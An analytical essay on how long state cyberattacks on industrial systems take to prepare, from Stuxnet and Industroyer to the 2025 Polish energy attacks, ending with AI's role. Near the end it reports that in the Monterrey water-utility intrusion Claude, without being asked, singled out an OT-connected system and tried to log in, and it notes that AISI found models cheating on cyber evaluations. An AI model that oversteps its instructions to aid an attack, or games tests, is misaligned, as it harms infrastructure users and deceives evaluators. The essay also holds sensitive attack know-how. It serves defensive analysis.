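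Brandon Valeriano, who reviewed Slayton's article, objected that Stuxnet is probably an outlier. Slayton replied that it deserves study because it achieved physical effects through computers, which many states would like to do. That is a good reason to study Stuxnet, but it doesn't show that Stuxnet's cost is a guide to the cost of other attacks. Triton's developers needed a controller costing perhaps $10,000, whereas Stuxnet's developers probably needed a secret enrichment cascade.

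She also estimates that both sides valued Iran's nuclear programme at around $10 billion a year, so neither was likely to be limiting its spending. Stuxnet is therefore better evidence of how long such a weapon takes to build than of how much it costs. Its makers could presumably have had almost any budget they asked for, but the first version still took about two years, including the wait for the plant.

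### The organisation behind the programmers

According to Slayton's *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (2017), intelligence was the main expense of Stuxnet. Engineers pass on much of the knowledge needed to run an industrial plant without writing it down, so hackers can't steal it from a computer and somebody has to get it from people on the ground. She thinks skilled labour, rather than technology, dominated the cost.

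This gives a very rough estimate of the number of people. Suppose the attackers spent $200 million, the low end of "hundreds of millions", entirely on staff costing $250,000 a year each. That would pay for 800 person-years, or 200 people for four years. Symantec estimated that a core team of five to ten people worked for six months, which is at most five person-years, less than one percent of the total. The real number of people was probably below 200, because agents and a test plant also cost a lot besides salaries. But even if the estimate is several times too high, the programmers were a small part of the operation.

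Most of the others would have been engineers who understood centrifuges, testers, intelligence officers who recruited and ran agents, and analysts who worked out what the stolen documents meant. Dark Reading names the reported Dutch agent as Erik van Sabben, an engineer working in Iran. He reportedly brought the program into Natanz, most likely hidden in a water pump. He would have needed a credible job and access to the site, but not the ability to write code.

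Attackers also need linguists to read the stolen manuals and write emails that the victim's employees will open. Sandworm could do much of this without outside help because Russian and Ukrainian are so close. A state whose hackers can't read the target's language would need more people and probably more time, so Sandworm's record overstates what others could do in Ukraine.

Max Smeets argues in *No Shortcuts* (2022), his book on why states struggle to build military cyber forces, that such a force needs other staff besides programmers and people who find software flaws, and an organisation that makes them all work together. The political scientist Jon Lindsay concluded from Stuxnet in 2013 that attacks of this kind are hard enough to favour strong states over weak ones. Nozomi's reconstruction of Triton is only a partial counterexample, since its three researchers started from a copy of the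 weapon.

### What more people cannot speed up

A government in a hurry can shorten some of this work by hiring more people. Several teams can look for flaws in different devices at once. Industroyer's four protocol modules were separate enough that four groups could have written them at the same time. More analysts can get through stolen drawings faster, and extra testers help if there is enough equipment for them to use.

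Other stages depend on somebody or something outside the attackers' control. An agent needs time to get a job at the plant and win colleagues' trust. Hackers who send malicious emails have to wait until an employee opens one, and that employee may have no useful access. If the payload depends on how the plant behaves over a month, somebody has to watch the plant for that long. Physical tests are also hard to speed up, especially if the aim is to wear machines out slowly.

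Adding people can even increase the risk of discovery, because more hackers in one network create more unusual logins and traffic. The last steps before an attack, where the Triton hackers failed twice, are also hard to divide, because somebody has to put the parts together, test the whole weapon and fix what fails.

So the labour figures are a poor basis for predicting lead times. Attackers save the most time by doing the slow parts before anyone has decided to attack the target, by keeping agents in place, maintaining access and storing knowledge of it.

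### The cases to 2017

The confidence ratings in this table refer to the dates. Confidence in team size is low for every attack, because no source gives a full head count for any of them.

| Case | Programme time | Intrusion time | Evidence about the team | Confidence in the times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, valve attack (2007) | About 24 months | Unknown | Symantec judged the skill and effort similar to the later versions | Moderate; work probably began before the first trace |
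| Stuxnet, speed attack (2009–10) | 48–50 months to visible damage, including the valve attack | Up to 7 months from the first known infections | Symantec: core team of 5–10 for six months. The Langner Group: at least six specialists, plus Windows programmers | Moderate for the build date; low for the attack, since Stuxnet's role in the damage is inferred |
| First Ukrainian blackout (2015) | 19 months | About 7 months, or up to 19 if the access of 2014 lasted | Six GRU officers charged, none linked by name to the blackout | Moderate |
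| Second Ukrainian blackout (2016) | 31 months, including the first attack; unknown for Industroyer alone | About 8 months (possible range 2–11) | The same six officers; Industroyer's developers unidentified | Moderate for intrusion time, low for programme time |
| Triton (2017) | Unknown; 39 months is the age of the group's tools | About 13 months to the August shutdown, or 2–3 on the prosecutors' date | One programmer charged; FireEye thought entire teams at his institute were possibly involved | Low |

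## Industroyer2 and the shorter preparations of 2022

No one reported another use of Industroyer for more than five years after the 2016 Kyiv blackout. In April 2022, six weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Sandworm tried to cut the power in one region with a new version of Industroyer. In October, the group attacked the substations of another Ukrainian organisation without using specialised malware. According to published accounts, preparation took about two weeks for the first attack and two months for the second, compared with seven or eight months for the blackouts of 2015 and 2016.

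Some of that drop is real, because Sandworm had less to learn and less to build. But neither figure covers the whole preparation. Defenders also stopped the first attack, and nobody can show that the second one worked.

### The blackout planned for 8 April 2022

The target in April was a regional energy company. ESET, which had helped uncover the original Industroyer, investigated with CERT-UA, the Ukrainian government's computer emergency team. They named the new version Industroyer2.

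The hackers were in the company's office network by 17 February, a week before the invasion, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2023). SC Media reported that Ukrainian officials said the breach seemed to date from late February, and the South China Morning Post quoted CERT-UA's statement that it came "no later than" February. Nobody has established how the hackers got in or how they crossed from the office network to the control network.

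They used the following weeks to collect details of eight high-voltage substations. The payload has a compile timestamp of 23 March. ESET's *Industroyer2* gives a timeline, to the minute, for Friday 8 April. At 14:58 UTC, programs that erase data were due to start on the company's Windows, Linux and Solaris computers, so that its staff could not easily regain control. At 15:02 an operator scheduled Industroyer2 to start at 16:10 and open the circuit breakers. At 16:20 another data-erasing program was to remove the evidence.

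The defenders stopped Industroyer2 before it cut any power. The Idaho analysts think the company probably realised what was happening only just before the payload was due to start, and that a successful attack could have left more than two million people without electricity. The program was already on a machine in the control network with its start time set, so MITRE (2023) understates how close the attack came when it describes Industroyer2 as discovered before it was deployed.

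Because of this, nobody knows how well the weapon would have worked on the real substations. Several researchers have run a second copy of it against simulated equipment, and it sent the intended commands. Makrakis judged in *Industroyer2* that the weapon's developers had implemented the industrial communications properly, which was an improvement on the relay tool of 2016. The simulation could not show whether the target list was right or how the grid would have responded.

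### Why 16 days is the wrong figure

According to its compile timestamp, Industroyer2 was compiled 16 days before the planned blackout. ESET inferred from this that the attackers had planned for more than two weeks. That is sound as a minimum, but the 16 days are a badly misleading estimate of how long the weapon took to make.

Sandworm finished building this copy of the payload on 23 March, so the time from then to 8 April can't be the build time. The group may have spent it placing the erasers or waiting for a particular date. It may also have been busy with other targets. The Windows eraser, CaddyWiper, had hit a Ukrainian bank on 14 March and a government body on 1 April, and ESET found the same script in the networks of the bank and the energy company.

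Most of the work on Industroyer2 had been done years earlier. ESET has high confidence that the developers worked from the source code of the 2016 weapon, in particular one of its four protocol modules. They turned the module into a standalone program, moved the list of targets into it, and replaced its readable progress messages with error codes, perhaps to make analysis harder. They could have made most of these changes at any time after 2016.

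The programme time for the operation against this company was at least 50 days, counting from 17 February. For the weapon, it was more than five years, because the first version was ready by December 2016.

A more useful interval is the 34 days from 17 February to 23 March. The target list is built into the program, so the developers had to recompile it for each new victim, as ESET points out. They must therefore have known which addresses and breakers to target by 23 March. If Sandworm entered the network around 17 February and knew nothing about the company beforehand, it needed about five weeks to learn about eight substations and build a payload for them.

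The five-week estimate may be too short, because February is only the latest month in which the hackers could have got in. Sandworm had been trying to get into Ukrainian energy companies since at least 2014, and if it had been inside this one since 2021, the estimate would leave out most of the espionage.

Ukraine's grid connections also changed during those weeks. Its grid was connected to Russia's until the invasion, and SC Media reports that the war brought forward a plan to join the European grid. This change would have disrupted an attack designed to make the whole system unstable. A payload that opens particular breakers presumably needed no changes, because a substation's equipment keeps the same addresses when the grid connects to a different neighbour.

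### The second copy

The best evidence on adaptation time is a second copy of Industroyer2, found on a public malware-testing service. Netresec's *Industroyer2 IEC-104 Analysis* (2022) compared its target list with the one in the copy from the energy company. The second copy would have contacted three stations and switched 68 numbered outputs, many of them probably circuit breakers, while the energy company's copy listed eight stations and 110 outputs. Netresec found no clear overlap between the two lists.

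Both copies are timestamped 23 March. They were probably built only a few hours apart, though it is unclear which came first because one of the published times has no stated time zone. So once Sandworm had the details of another set of substations, it could produce a weapon for them the same day.

This is the shortest adaptation time in the public record, but it covers only the last step. Someone had to find out beforehand which outputs existed at the three stations, what each one controlled and which type of command it would accept, because the program did not look for any of this itself. The developers may have had both lists for weeks and built the two copies in one sitting. Makrakis suggests that the second list may point to another company, which Sandworm would also have had to break into first. It could equally be another part of the same company's network.

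Sandworm needed much less effort for the coding in 2022 than in 2016, but apparently not for the espionage. The target lists suggest that its reconnaissance was more thorough the second time. In *A Tale of Two Industroyers*, Salazar, Castro and colleagues ran both generations of the program in a simulated grid. One of the 2016 modules sent each breaker two types of command in turn, and they guess that the attackers did not know which type the equipment would accept. In 2022 the attackers had matched the type of command to each output.

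### The limits of reusing a weapon

Salazar and colleagues also tested how easily the 2016 weapon could move to other equipment by running its module for communication inside a substation against real protection devices from two manufacturers. The module changed the switches on an ABB device, at least when the device was in testing mode. On two families of Siemens devices, it either failed to interpret the device's description of itself or sent commands that had no physical effect. They concluded that the developers had built this module for ABB equipment.

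The 2017 description of Industroyer as a framework for attacking other grids seems true of only some modules. For a substation with Siemens devices, the developers would have had to do more programming and testing. In 2022 they used a module that needed only a new list of devices. Its protocol carries commands from a control room to many substations, so a single machine could reach all eight targets. Sandworm may have chosen this module because it needed the least work, although the company's equipment may have required it.

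Reuse also had a drawback for the attackers, because defenders had spent five years studying the first version. Industrial Cyber's *INDUSTROYER.V2 malware allows hackers to embed customized configurations that modify behavior* quotes the security company Mandiant as saying that some detection rules it had written for the 2016 program also detected the new one. *Industroyer2, the ampere strikes back*, published by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, credits research on the first version with making it possible to stop the second. A new program would have taken Sandworm longer to write but would have been harder to recognise.

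### The substation attack of October 2022

Sandworm's next attack avoided this problem because there was almost no malware to recognise. The main account is *Sandworm Disrupts Power in Ukraine Using a Novel Attack Against Operational Technology* (2023), by Proska, Wolfram and colleagues, who investigated the attack for Mandiant.

Sandworm was in the victim's network by June 2022, when it installed a backdoor on an internet-facing server. It later reached the machine that hosted the control software for the victim's substations, and may have had access to that software for up to three months. On 10 October it used the software to send commands that probably opened the substations' circuit breakers. Two days later it erased data on the victim's office computers.

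The control software, MicroSCADA, has its own programming language for operating a substation and translates instructions in that language into messages the equipment can use. Sandworm gave it a short list of these instructions, so the group did not need anything like Industroyer's protocol modules. As in 2015, the hackers were living off the land, but this time they prepared the commands in advance instead of working through the operators' screens by hand.

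They were also lucky that their victim ran a version of MicroSCADA so old that the manufacturer no longer supported it. That version accepted such instructions by default, a setting the manufacturer had changed in 2014. SecurityWeek reports that MicroSCADA runs in more than 10,000 substations, but many of the newer installations would be harder to attack this way.

#### What the two months cover

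Mandiant's investigators think Sandworm may have developed the industrial part of the attack "in as little as two months". They counted from when Sandworm reached the control software, probably in July at the earliest, to 23 September, the timestamp on a small script that set off the attack. Both dates are uncertain.

The two-month figure therefore covers only the time in which the hackers could study the control software and write instructions for it, not the time they needed to reach it. Dark Reading's *Sandworm Cyberattackers Down Ukrainian Power Grid During Missile Strikes* still says the whole attack took two months to prepare. Counting from June, the intrusion lasted between three and a half and four months, or longer if Sandworm had got in before anyone noticed. The comparable times were seven months in 2015 and eight in 2016, so the time seems to have fallen by about half, rather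 than by the three quarters that the two-month figure would imply.

The two-month estimate could also be too long or too short. The investigators never recovered the file containing the instructions, so they used the date of the script that launched it. Sandworm could have finished the instructions well before 23 September or still been changing them in October. The group had also deleted other traces from the control system, so it may have removed evidence of earlier work.

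If the script dates the end of the work, the weapon then sat unused for 17 days. Mandiant's investigators suspect that Sandworm was waiting for a particular moment, because the attack coincided with the first day of a series of missile strikes on Ukrainian infrastructure, including in the victim's city, but they say they lack the evidence to establish a link. If Sandworm was waiting, it could have attacked sooner.

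Sandworm also saved time by attempting less. When it caused the blackouts of 2015 and 2016, it also sabotaged the control network in several other ways, such as disabling backup power supplies or attacking protective relays. In October 2022 the hackers only sent the switching commands and left the control system intact. Mandiant attributes the simpler attacks partly to the pace of the war.

The eraser seems to have worked against the rest of the plan. Sandworm had carefully removed traces from the control system, but then ran the eraser only on the office network, where it drew attention to the intrusion without destroying the remaining evidence. Proska and colleagues suggest that different people or subteams may not have coordinated. If so, more than one group worked on this small operation, though nothing indicates how many people were involved.

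#### Maschmeyer's replies

A fast, precise attack on a power grid is hard to reconcile with Maschmeyer's theory that speed, intensity and control trade off against one another. In his 2024 article, he gives three reasons why the case weakens the theory less than it seems to.

Maschmeyer first replies that Sandworm had been preparing for years. Its 2016 attack had involved the same manufacturer's control systems, and he thinks the group would almost certainly have failed in 2022 without what it learned in 2015 and 2016. Tests by Salazar and colleagues partly support him, since they also suggest that the 2016 target was ABB equipment, and MicroSCADA was an ABB product until 2022. Sandworm probably carried over knowledge of how such substations work, because the 2016 program mostly bypassed the control software and sent its commands directly to the equipment. Maschmeyer accepts that two months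 is still a significant improvement.

This reply is convincing, but it is less useful to a planner than to the theory. It shows that a newcomer could not have done the same in two months. An experienced group has already done the earlier years of work, so it needs only roughly two months to prepare its next attack.

His second reply is that Sandworm may have had help from an insider. The investigators could not tell how it got in, and in a different case Mandiant had seen Russian operators use data centres in occupied territory to break into a company's network. Maschmeyer calls the idea speculative and revised the article after publication to stress this. An insider's help would also account for less than he implies, because the two months begin when Sandworm reached the control software. Help with getting into the network would not have shortened them unless the insider had also explained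 how the software was set up.

The third reply is that the cyberattack may not have caused an outage. Mandiant says it did. But Russia fired 84 cruise missiles and sent 24 drones against 20 Ukrainian cities at the time, according to Dark Reading, and the strikes alone caused huge blackouts. Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cybersecurity official who took part in the investigation, told Maschmeyer that it was unclear whether the cyberattack or the strikes had caused the outage. So Sandworm needed two months to prepare an attempt, but it is uncertain whether that was enough time to produce a working weapon. For anyone relying on the two-month figure, this uncertainty is a more serious problem than the possible insider.

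### Viasat and UKRTelecom

Two attacks on communications companies in the first weeks of the war are useful comparisons, though neither targeted an industrial control system. Maschmeyer estimated how long each took to prepare.

The first attack disabled satellite modems just as the invasion began, on a network run by the American company Viasat, whose customers included Ukraine's army. Maschmeyer thinks the program behind it, AcidRain, most likely took more than a year of intensive work, while most of the data erasers that Russia used at the same time took a few weeks at most. The modems were unusable until customers replaced them. But the Ukrainian forces had other ways to communicate, and the damage spread to thousands of customers elsewhere in Europe. On 19 April, almost two months after the attack, the manufacturer Enercon reported that over 95 percent of the affected wind turbines were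 back online, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm.

The second attack hit UKRTelecom, a large Ukrainian internet provider, in March 2022. The attackers prepared it in about a month, and it cut off more than 80 percent of the company's customers for nearly a day without spreading to anyone else. They logged in as an employee living in Russian-occupied territory. Maschmeyer doubts that the employee handed over the password willingly. Earlier attempts to disrupt the company from outside had achieved much less.

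The insider does not necessarily explain why one attack took a month to prepare and the other a year, because the attacks also differed in other ways. The Viasat attackers needed a program that would permanently disable many devices of a particular kind, while the UKRTelecom attackers could cause an outage from inside the company's systems without having to destroy equipment. An insider mainly saves time on getting in and finding the right systems. For an attack designed for a particular plant, the attackers would still have to develop and test whatever the insider's access let them install.

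In a similar case in December 2023, Sandworm knocked out the mobile network of Kyivstar, which has millions of customers. The head of cybersecurity at Ukraine's security service said the hackers had got in through someone inside the company. This attack and the one on UKRTelecom both fit the wartime pattern Maschmeyer describes, in which occupying territory gave Russia access to people and equipment. A state that isn't at war with its target would have to recruit or place an insider, which can take longer than hacking.

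### INCONTROLLER, a toolkit for many targets

On 13 April 2022, the day after the news about Industroyer2, CISA and other US agencies warned of a different kind of industrial weapon. It was a toolkit, which Mandiant called INCONTROLLER and Dragos called PIPEDREAM, for finding and manipulating Schneider Electric and Omron controllers, as well as servers that use a common standard for exchanging industrial data. Factories, power stations and many other facilities use such equipment. Dragos believed that a state had developed the toolkit and that nobody had yet used it to cause damage.

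INCONTROLLER's developers did the work that attacks on many targets would have in common, such as learning to communicate with the controllers and change their programs, so an attacker could choose the site later. Stuxnet, by contrast, checked that it was at Natanz before it acted, and Industroyer2 carried the addresses of particular breakers.

A state can do this work before it has a target or a deadline. Once it chooses a target, the remaining lead time is closer to the time it takes to adapt a tool than to build one. But as with Triton, mastering the controller is not enough to break a machine, so the attackers would still have to study the particular plant. They would also have to gain access to its controllers.

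INCONTROLLER's development time is unknown. Its discovery also shows a risk of stockpiling such tools, because defenders at thousands of sites could start looking for it before any reported use.

### First attacks and repeats

The 2022 cases differ mainly in how much the attackers already had when they started. The entry dates in this table are the latest possible, so the intrusion times are minimums.

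| Attack | Interval | Length | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industroyer2 | 17 February to 8 April | At least 50 days | Intrusion time |
| Industroyer2 | 17 February to 23 March | At least 34 days | Learning the substations and refitting the payload |
| Industroyer2, second copy | Both builds on 23 March | Probably a few hours | Rebuilding for another target list already in hand |
| October substation attack | June to 10 October | At least 3½–4 months | Intrusion time |
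| October substation attack | About July to 23 September | About 2 months | Studying the control software and preparing commands |
| Viasat | Not dated | Probably over a year | Total preparation, first use against these modems |
| UKRTelecom | Not dated | About a month | Total preparation, with an employee's password |

In Stuxnet, Triton and the original Industroyer, most of the technical effort went into learning how to manipulate a type of equipment for the first time. Anyone who attacks the same type later can skip nearly all of that work. Mandiant, quoted by Industrial Cyber, says tools like Industroyer2 can be reused against one victim after another because they rely on functions available to anyone who can reach the equipment, so fixing a single flaw doesn't stop them.

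Sandworm knew the type of substation it attacked in October but had not used this method before. Mandiant's investigators expect that Russia could quickly develop similar attacks on control software from other manufacturers. That is plausible, because most such software has some built-in way of issuing commands. But each product has its own language and settings, and the next victim may keep its software up to date.

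Every repeat attack needed a current description of the site and access to the victim's control network, which nobody has found a way to reuse at another company. At the energy company in April, the hackers needed the address of every device, the outputs worth switching, and the name of the legitimate program that Industroyer2 had to shut down first to keep it from interfering. They had also stolen passwords, which the eraser for Linux and Solaris machines used to spread. Gathering all this is mostly espionage, so it depends more on the victim's habits and defences than on the attackers' programming.

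Defenders learn from repeated attacks too. Maschmeyer thinks the skill Ukraine's defenders gained over nearly a decade of attacks may be the main reason Russia's wartime operations did so little damage. In 2015 the power companies could only restore power after the breakers had opened, but in April 2022 the energy company, CERT-UA and ESET stopped the payload on the day it was due to run. An experienced group can now probably refit a grid weapon within weeks of breaking into a new victim's network, but neither of Sandworm's two faster attempts is confirmed to have caused a blackout.

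## Industrial attacks and AI assistance since 2023

Sandworm's two attacks of 2022 suggested that an experienced group could prepare an attack on a power grid in between five weeks and four months. Investigators have since worked out how long several more attacks on industrial systems took to prepare. The quickest took eleven days, but the attackers only stopped the plant's controllers and built nothing specifically for it. Two others took about as long as the attacks that caused the blackouts of 2015 and 2016.

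### Lviv, January 2024

Late on 22 January 2024, hackers disrupted the heating in part of Lviv, in western Ukraine, while temperatures were below zero. Graham, Ahlers and O'Meara (2024) write in *Impact of FrostyGoop ICS Malware on Connected OT Systems*, a report for Dragos, that the heating company supplied more than 600 apartment buildings and needed almost two days to recover. A spokesperson for Ukraine's security service told The Record, a cybersecurity news site, that the attack affected about 600 households. Local media said the outage was in a district of around 100,000 people, which is much more consistent with 600 buildings than with 600 households.

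The hackers may have got in on 17 April 2023, through a flaw in a router that faced the internet, and within nine days they had installed a hidden way back in. Their next recorded activity was stealing passwords on 30 November and 14 December. If the April date is right, the intrusion took about nine months, slightly longer than Sandworm needed in 2015 or 2016. But the hackers left no trace for seven of those months. They may have been quietly studying the heating system, or they may have had no use for their access until winter, when a loss of heat would do the most harm. Counting from the first password theft, the intrusion took less than eight weeks.

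FrostyGoop, the program that Dragos links to the attack, was not specific to Lviv. It sends commands in Modbus, an open protocol from 1979 that nearly every industry uses. Its developers took the Modbus code from a public library and could read the protocol's documentation, which Triton's developers could not do for the protocol they needed. Nobody has dated FrostyGoop's development, but it probably didn't take long. The hackers still had to know which values to change on Lviv's heating controllers to make them report false measurements and the heating system malfunction.

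Dragos infers that FrostyGoop was the program used. The company found copies in April 2024 and at first judged, with low confidence, that they were for testing. An accompanying file contained the address of a controller of the same make as those in Lviv.

The heating company had not properly separated its router, servers and heating controllers, so the hackers could send commands directly to the controllers. They didn't have to move from an office network to a control network, but they still did not work quickly.

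### Poland, December 2025

On 29 December 2025, during snow and freezing weather in Poland, hackers attacked at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company and two plants that produce both heat and electricity. The main account, the *Energy Sector Incident Report* by Poland's national computer emergency team, CERT Polska, compares the attacks to arson. There were three very different intrusion times across the sites.

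The longest intrusion was at the larger heat plant, which serves almost half a million customers. Intruders left their first traces there between March and May 2025. They were particularly interested in the control systems, and in July they copied the network's whole database of user accounts. The activity then stopped until late in the year. The intrusion lasted seven to ten months if one group was behind both periods of activity, which CERT Polska thinks likely but could not fully confirm. Despite this preparation, the attackers only tried to erase the plant's computers. Security software stopped the malware on more than 100 machines, and a slightly modified version failed the same day. Compile timestamps suggest that the attackers built the first version three days before the attack and the second during it. Neither version required any knowledge of how the plant worked.

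The earliest trace of the attackers at the wind and solar farms dates from 8 December, three weeks before the attack. They damaged the controllers that connect each site to the grid company. The company lost remote contact with the sites, but they kept generating electricity. The attackers could hit 30 sites in one day because the sites were alike. Every site had a firewall that accepted logins from the internet with only a password, and much of the equipment still had its factory passwords. The attackers also seem to have automated some of the damage.

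Three weeks is a minimum, because the attackers reset the firewalls, which erased the logs that would have shown when they got in. They had also done some work beforehand. The corrupted software they loaded onto one make of controller had a version number that none of the sites used, so they had probably obtained a copy elsewhere.

The eleven-day attack hit the smaller heat plant, which supplies about 50,000 residents. According to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, the attackers reached it from one of the wind farms, through a private mobile network that the grid company used to communicate with its sites. They began scanning that network on 18 December, found a controller at the heat plant that used a factory password, and spent a week exploring the plant's systems. On 29 December they shut down a steam turbine and the water treatment system.

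The attackers didn't need to understand steam turbines to do this, because they used the controllers' own stop function and set a password to keep the operators out. They failed to reach some motor drives, probably because their reconnaissance was incomplete. The operators restored the controllers from backups, and no customer lost heat or power. The plant's owner at first blamed a contractor's mistake. CERT Polska investigated only because it knew about the other attacks that day. Without them, this one would probably have been recorded as an accident.

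How much experience these times assume depends on who the attackers were. The Hacker News (2026) reports that CERT Polska linked the attacks in its first report to a group associated with Russia's FSB security service, while ESET and Dragos had pointed with moderate confidence to a different group. The FSB group is also known as Havex, after the espionage program already in use before 2015. According to The Record, a formal attribution to the FSB followed in July 2026, though CERT Polska named nobody for the smaller heat plant. If the attribution is right, the group that needed eleven days had more than a decade of practice in the energy sector.

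### Controllers open to the internet

Many recent attackers have needed even less preparation. In *The Password Was Still the Factory Default*, Hammer reviews the official record for American water plants, pipelines and power facilities and finds that every confirmed incident began with a basic weakness, such as a shared or unchanged password. In November 2023 hackers took over a controller at a Pennsylvania water station. The controller was reachable from the internet and still had its factory password. In January 2024 others guessed their way into a control screen in Muleshoe, Texas, and a water tank overflowed for 30 to 45 minutes.

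Such attacks have continued in 2026, though public accounts are thin. Freedom Bunker's *Illinois Reveals Attempted Dam Cyberattack* (2026) mentions a coordinated attack on more than 30 water systems in Minnesota in late July, which nobody has formally attributed, and an attempt on a small dam near Chicago in November. Nozomi Networks' *The UK Power Plant Shutdown and the Small-Operator Gap* describes a low-effort attack that shut down a British power plant for four days. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Low-skill pro-Russian hackers sabotage Western plants, water utilities* (2026) relays a Bloomberg investigation into volunteers who target utilities in 20 NATO countries. None of these accounts gives an intrusion time, which could be very short for an exposed controller with a factory password.

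Even against such easy targets, a more ambitious group of hackers linked to Iran spent 18 months building its toolkit, according to research by the security company Palo Alto Networks, summarised in ThreatRoundup's *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (2026). In 2023 the hackers put slogans on operators' screens. They then assembled tools for controllers from several manufacturers that let them copy a plant's control program, change it and show the operators false readings. Between March and June 2026, they gave one of their servers the means to reach another family of equipment every month. Extending the toolkit therefore seems to have been much faster than setting it up, as with Industroyer. US agencies reported in an April 2026 advisory that attacks of this kind by Iranian-affiliated hackers had caused disruptions and financial losses. The agencies documented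 no catastrophic physical failure, according to Eurasia Review's *The Cyberattack That Matters Most May Never Steal A File*.

Robert Lee of Dragos has suggested another reason why preparation time might be getting shorter. He told reporters in November 2026 that, until about 2021, infrastructure differed so much between countries and industries that attackers had to build each physically destructive attack individually (reported in HeadTopics' *爆増するサイバー攻撃、魔の手はITだけでなく「OT」にも 元米軍のセキュリティ専門家が警鐘*). The 2021 cut-off fits the discovery of INCONTROLLER in 2022 and FrostyGoop in 2024, both of which work on equipment found in many industries. But the attacker still has to study the particular plant.

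| Attack | Intrusion time | Work specific to the target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lviv heating, January 2024 | About 9 months, with 7 months of no recorded activity | Little: a general program, plus settings for the local controllers | Heating lost for up to two days |
| Larger Polish heat plant, December 2025 | 7–10 months, if one group was responsible throughout | None in the eraser | Blocked |
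| Polish wind and solar farms, December 2025 | At least 3 weeks | Little: the same damage at many similar sites | Remote contact lost, generation unaffected |
| Smaller Polish heat plant, December 2025 | 11 days from the first scan | Little: the controllers' own stop function | Brief shutdown, customers unaffected |

None of these attacks was bespoke in the way that Stuxnet or the original Industroyer was, so these times don't show that bespoke attacks have become faster since 2022. Attackers have saved time by choosing poorly protected targets and settling for effects that need little knowledge of the plant. A state that wanted to stop one particular well-defended facility couldn't count on either shortcut.

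### AI in real intrusions

Two of the recent cases show signs of AI use, but AI contributed little to the industrial part of either attack. At the Polish manufacturing company, the attackers used a data-wiping program in which one function had nonsensical comments and a different style from the rest of the code. CERT Polska thinks a language model probably wrote that function. It was apparently meant to destroy files faster than ordinary overwriting, but it was significantly slower.

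The second case, in Mexico, involved much more AI. In January 2026 an unknown attacker broke into the office network of a water and drainage utility serving the Monterrey area. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* examined over 350 files from the intrusion, most of them AI-written scripts. The attacker used Anthropic's Claude to plan the intrusion and write the tools, and OpenAI's GPT models for analysis. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), Claude also read manufacturers' documentation for control systems to suggest likely passwords.

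Without being asked to look for targets, Claude identified a system connected to the utility's industrial equipment as a valuable one. WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026) reports that Claude then tried to log in and failed. Claude also wrote and repeatedly improved a 17,000-line script that would have taken a human programmer at least weeks. But WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* reports that Dragos found the models invented no new techniques for attacking industrial systems. The attacker never reached the controls, so the case is evidence only about planning, programming and exploring a network.

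### The AI Security Institute's tests

The most systematic evidence comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new AI models. It gives models short tasks that each test one skill, and has them attempt whole attacks on simulated networks called cyber ranges.

One range, "The Last Ones", represents a company's office network with four subnetworks and about 20 machines. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from looking around to controlling the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May, a newer version finished six of ten attempts, as AISI reported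 in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

Ten attempts give only a rough success rate. If the two versions were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap this large more than a third of the time. But the newer version was also the first model to complete AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", which Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. It succeeded in three of ten attempts. The earlier version of Mythos Preview had failed, and so had OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder. Both got stuck in the ordinary computer network before reaching the industrial equipment, so their industrial skills went largely untested.

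AISI uses the short tasks to estimate how fast models are improving. It measures task length by the time a human expert would need, and finds the length at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 this was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or growing almost threefold a year. In February 2026 its estimate was every 4.7 months, or almost sixfold a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI doesn't know whether their results mark a faster trend or a single jump.

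The estimates are becoming less reliable as models approach the limit of the tests. The longest task takes a human 12 hours, only six take eight hours or more, and the best models solve nearly all of them. AISI also limits the computing each attempt may use, to keep results comparable, so the figures understate what a well-funded attacker could get out of the same model. On the other hand, AISI reported in July finding models cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations, which could inflate some results.

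In the most striking code analysis result, GPT-5.5 took 10 minutes and 22 seconds to work out how a program worked, a task AISI thought might take a human expert about 12 hours, Digital Today reports. That is about 70 times faster, though it's unclear from one task how typical this is.

States without access to the best American models would not be far behind. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best downloadable models trailed the leading closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months in 2025. Attackers can run downloadable models on their own computers, where the developer can't monitor the attackers or cut off their access. A full-length attempt on a cyber range was also cheap, at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, the strongest open model tested.

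### Which stages AI shortens

One view is that AI removes much of the time an industrial attack used to take. Attackers spent a lot of that time analysing unfamiliar code, writing programs and finding their way through networks, and models now do all three quickly. Triton's developers had to work out the controller's protocol and find a flaw in its software, and both jobs resemble the tasks in AISI's short tests. AI has already helped researchers decode fast16. Models might also make attacks more reliable by checking the code, which could plausibly have caught the mistake in the 2016 relay tool.

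The opposing view is that those stages were never the slowest. Writing and testing Stuxnet's code may have taken only six months of a programme of several years. A model can read stolen drawings in minutes, but somebody has to steal them first, and they may be out of date or leave out the unwritten knowledge that Slayton emphasised. Like extra staff, a model can't make a test controller arrive sooner or a machine wear out faster. It could help build a simulation of the plant, but one based on wrong information would give the attackers false confidence.

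AISI's tests mostly covered the stages that the first position is about.

| Stage | Covered by AISI's tests? | Other recent evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Getting into the network | Not in the ranges, where the model starts inside; some short tasks test related skills | AI helped plan the Monterrey intrusion |
| Analysing code and finding flaws | Yes, in short tasks | AI helped researchers decode fast16 |
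| Moving through a network | Yes, in both ranges | Claude explored the Monterrey utility's network |
| Avoiding detection | No: no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms | None |
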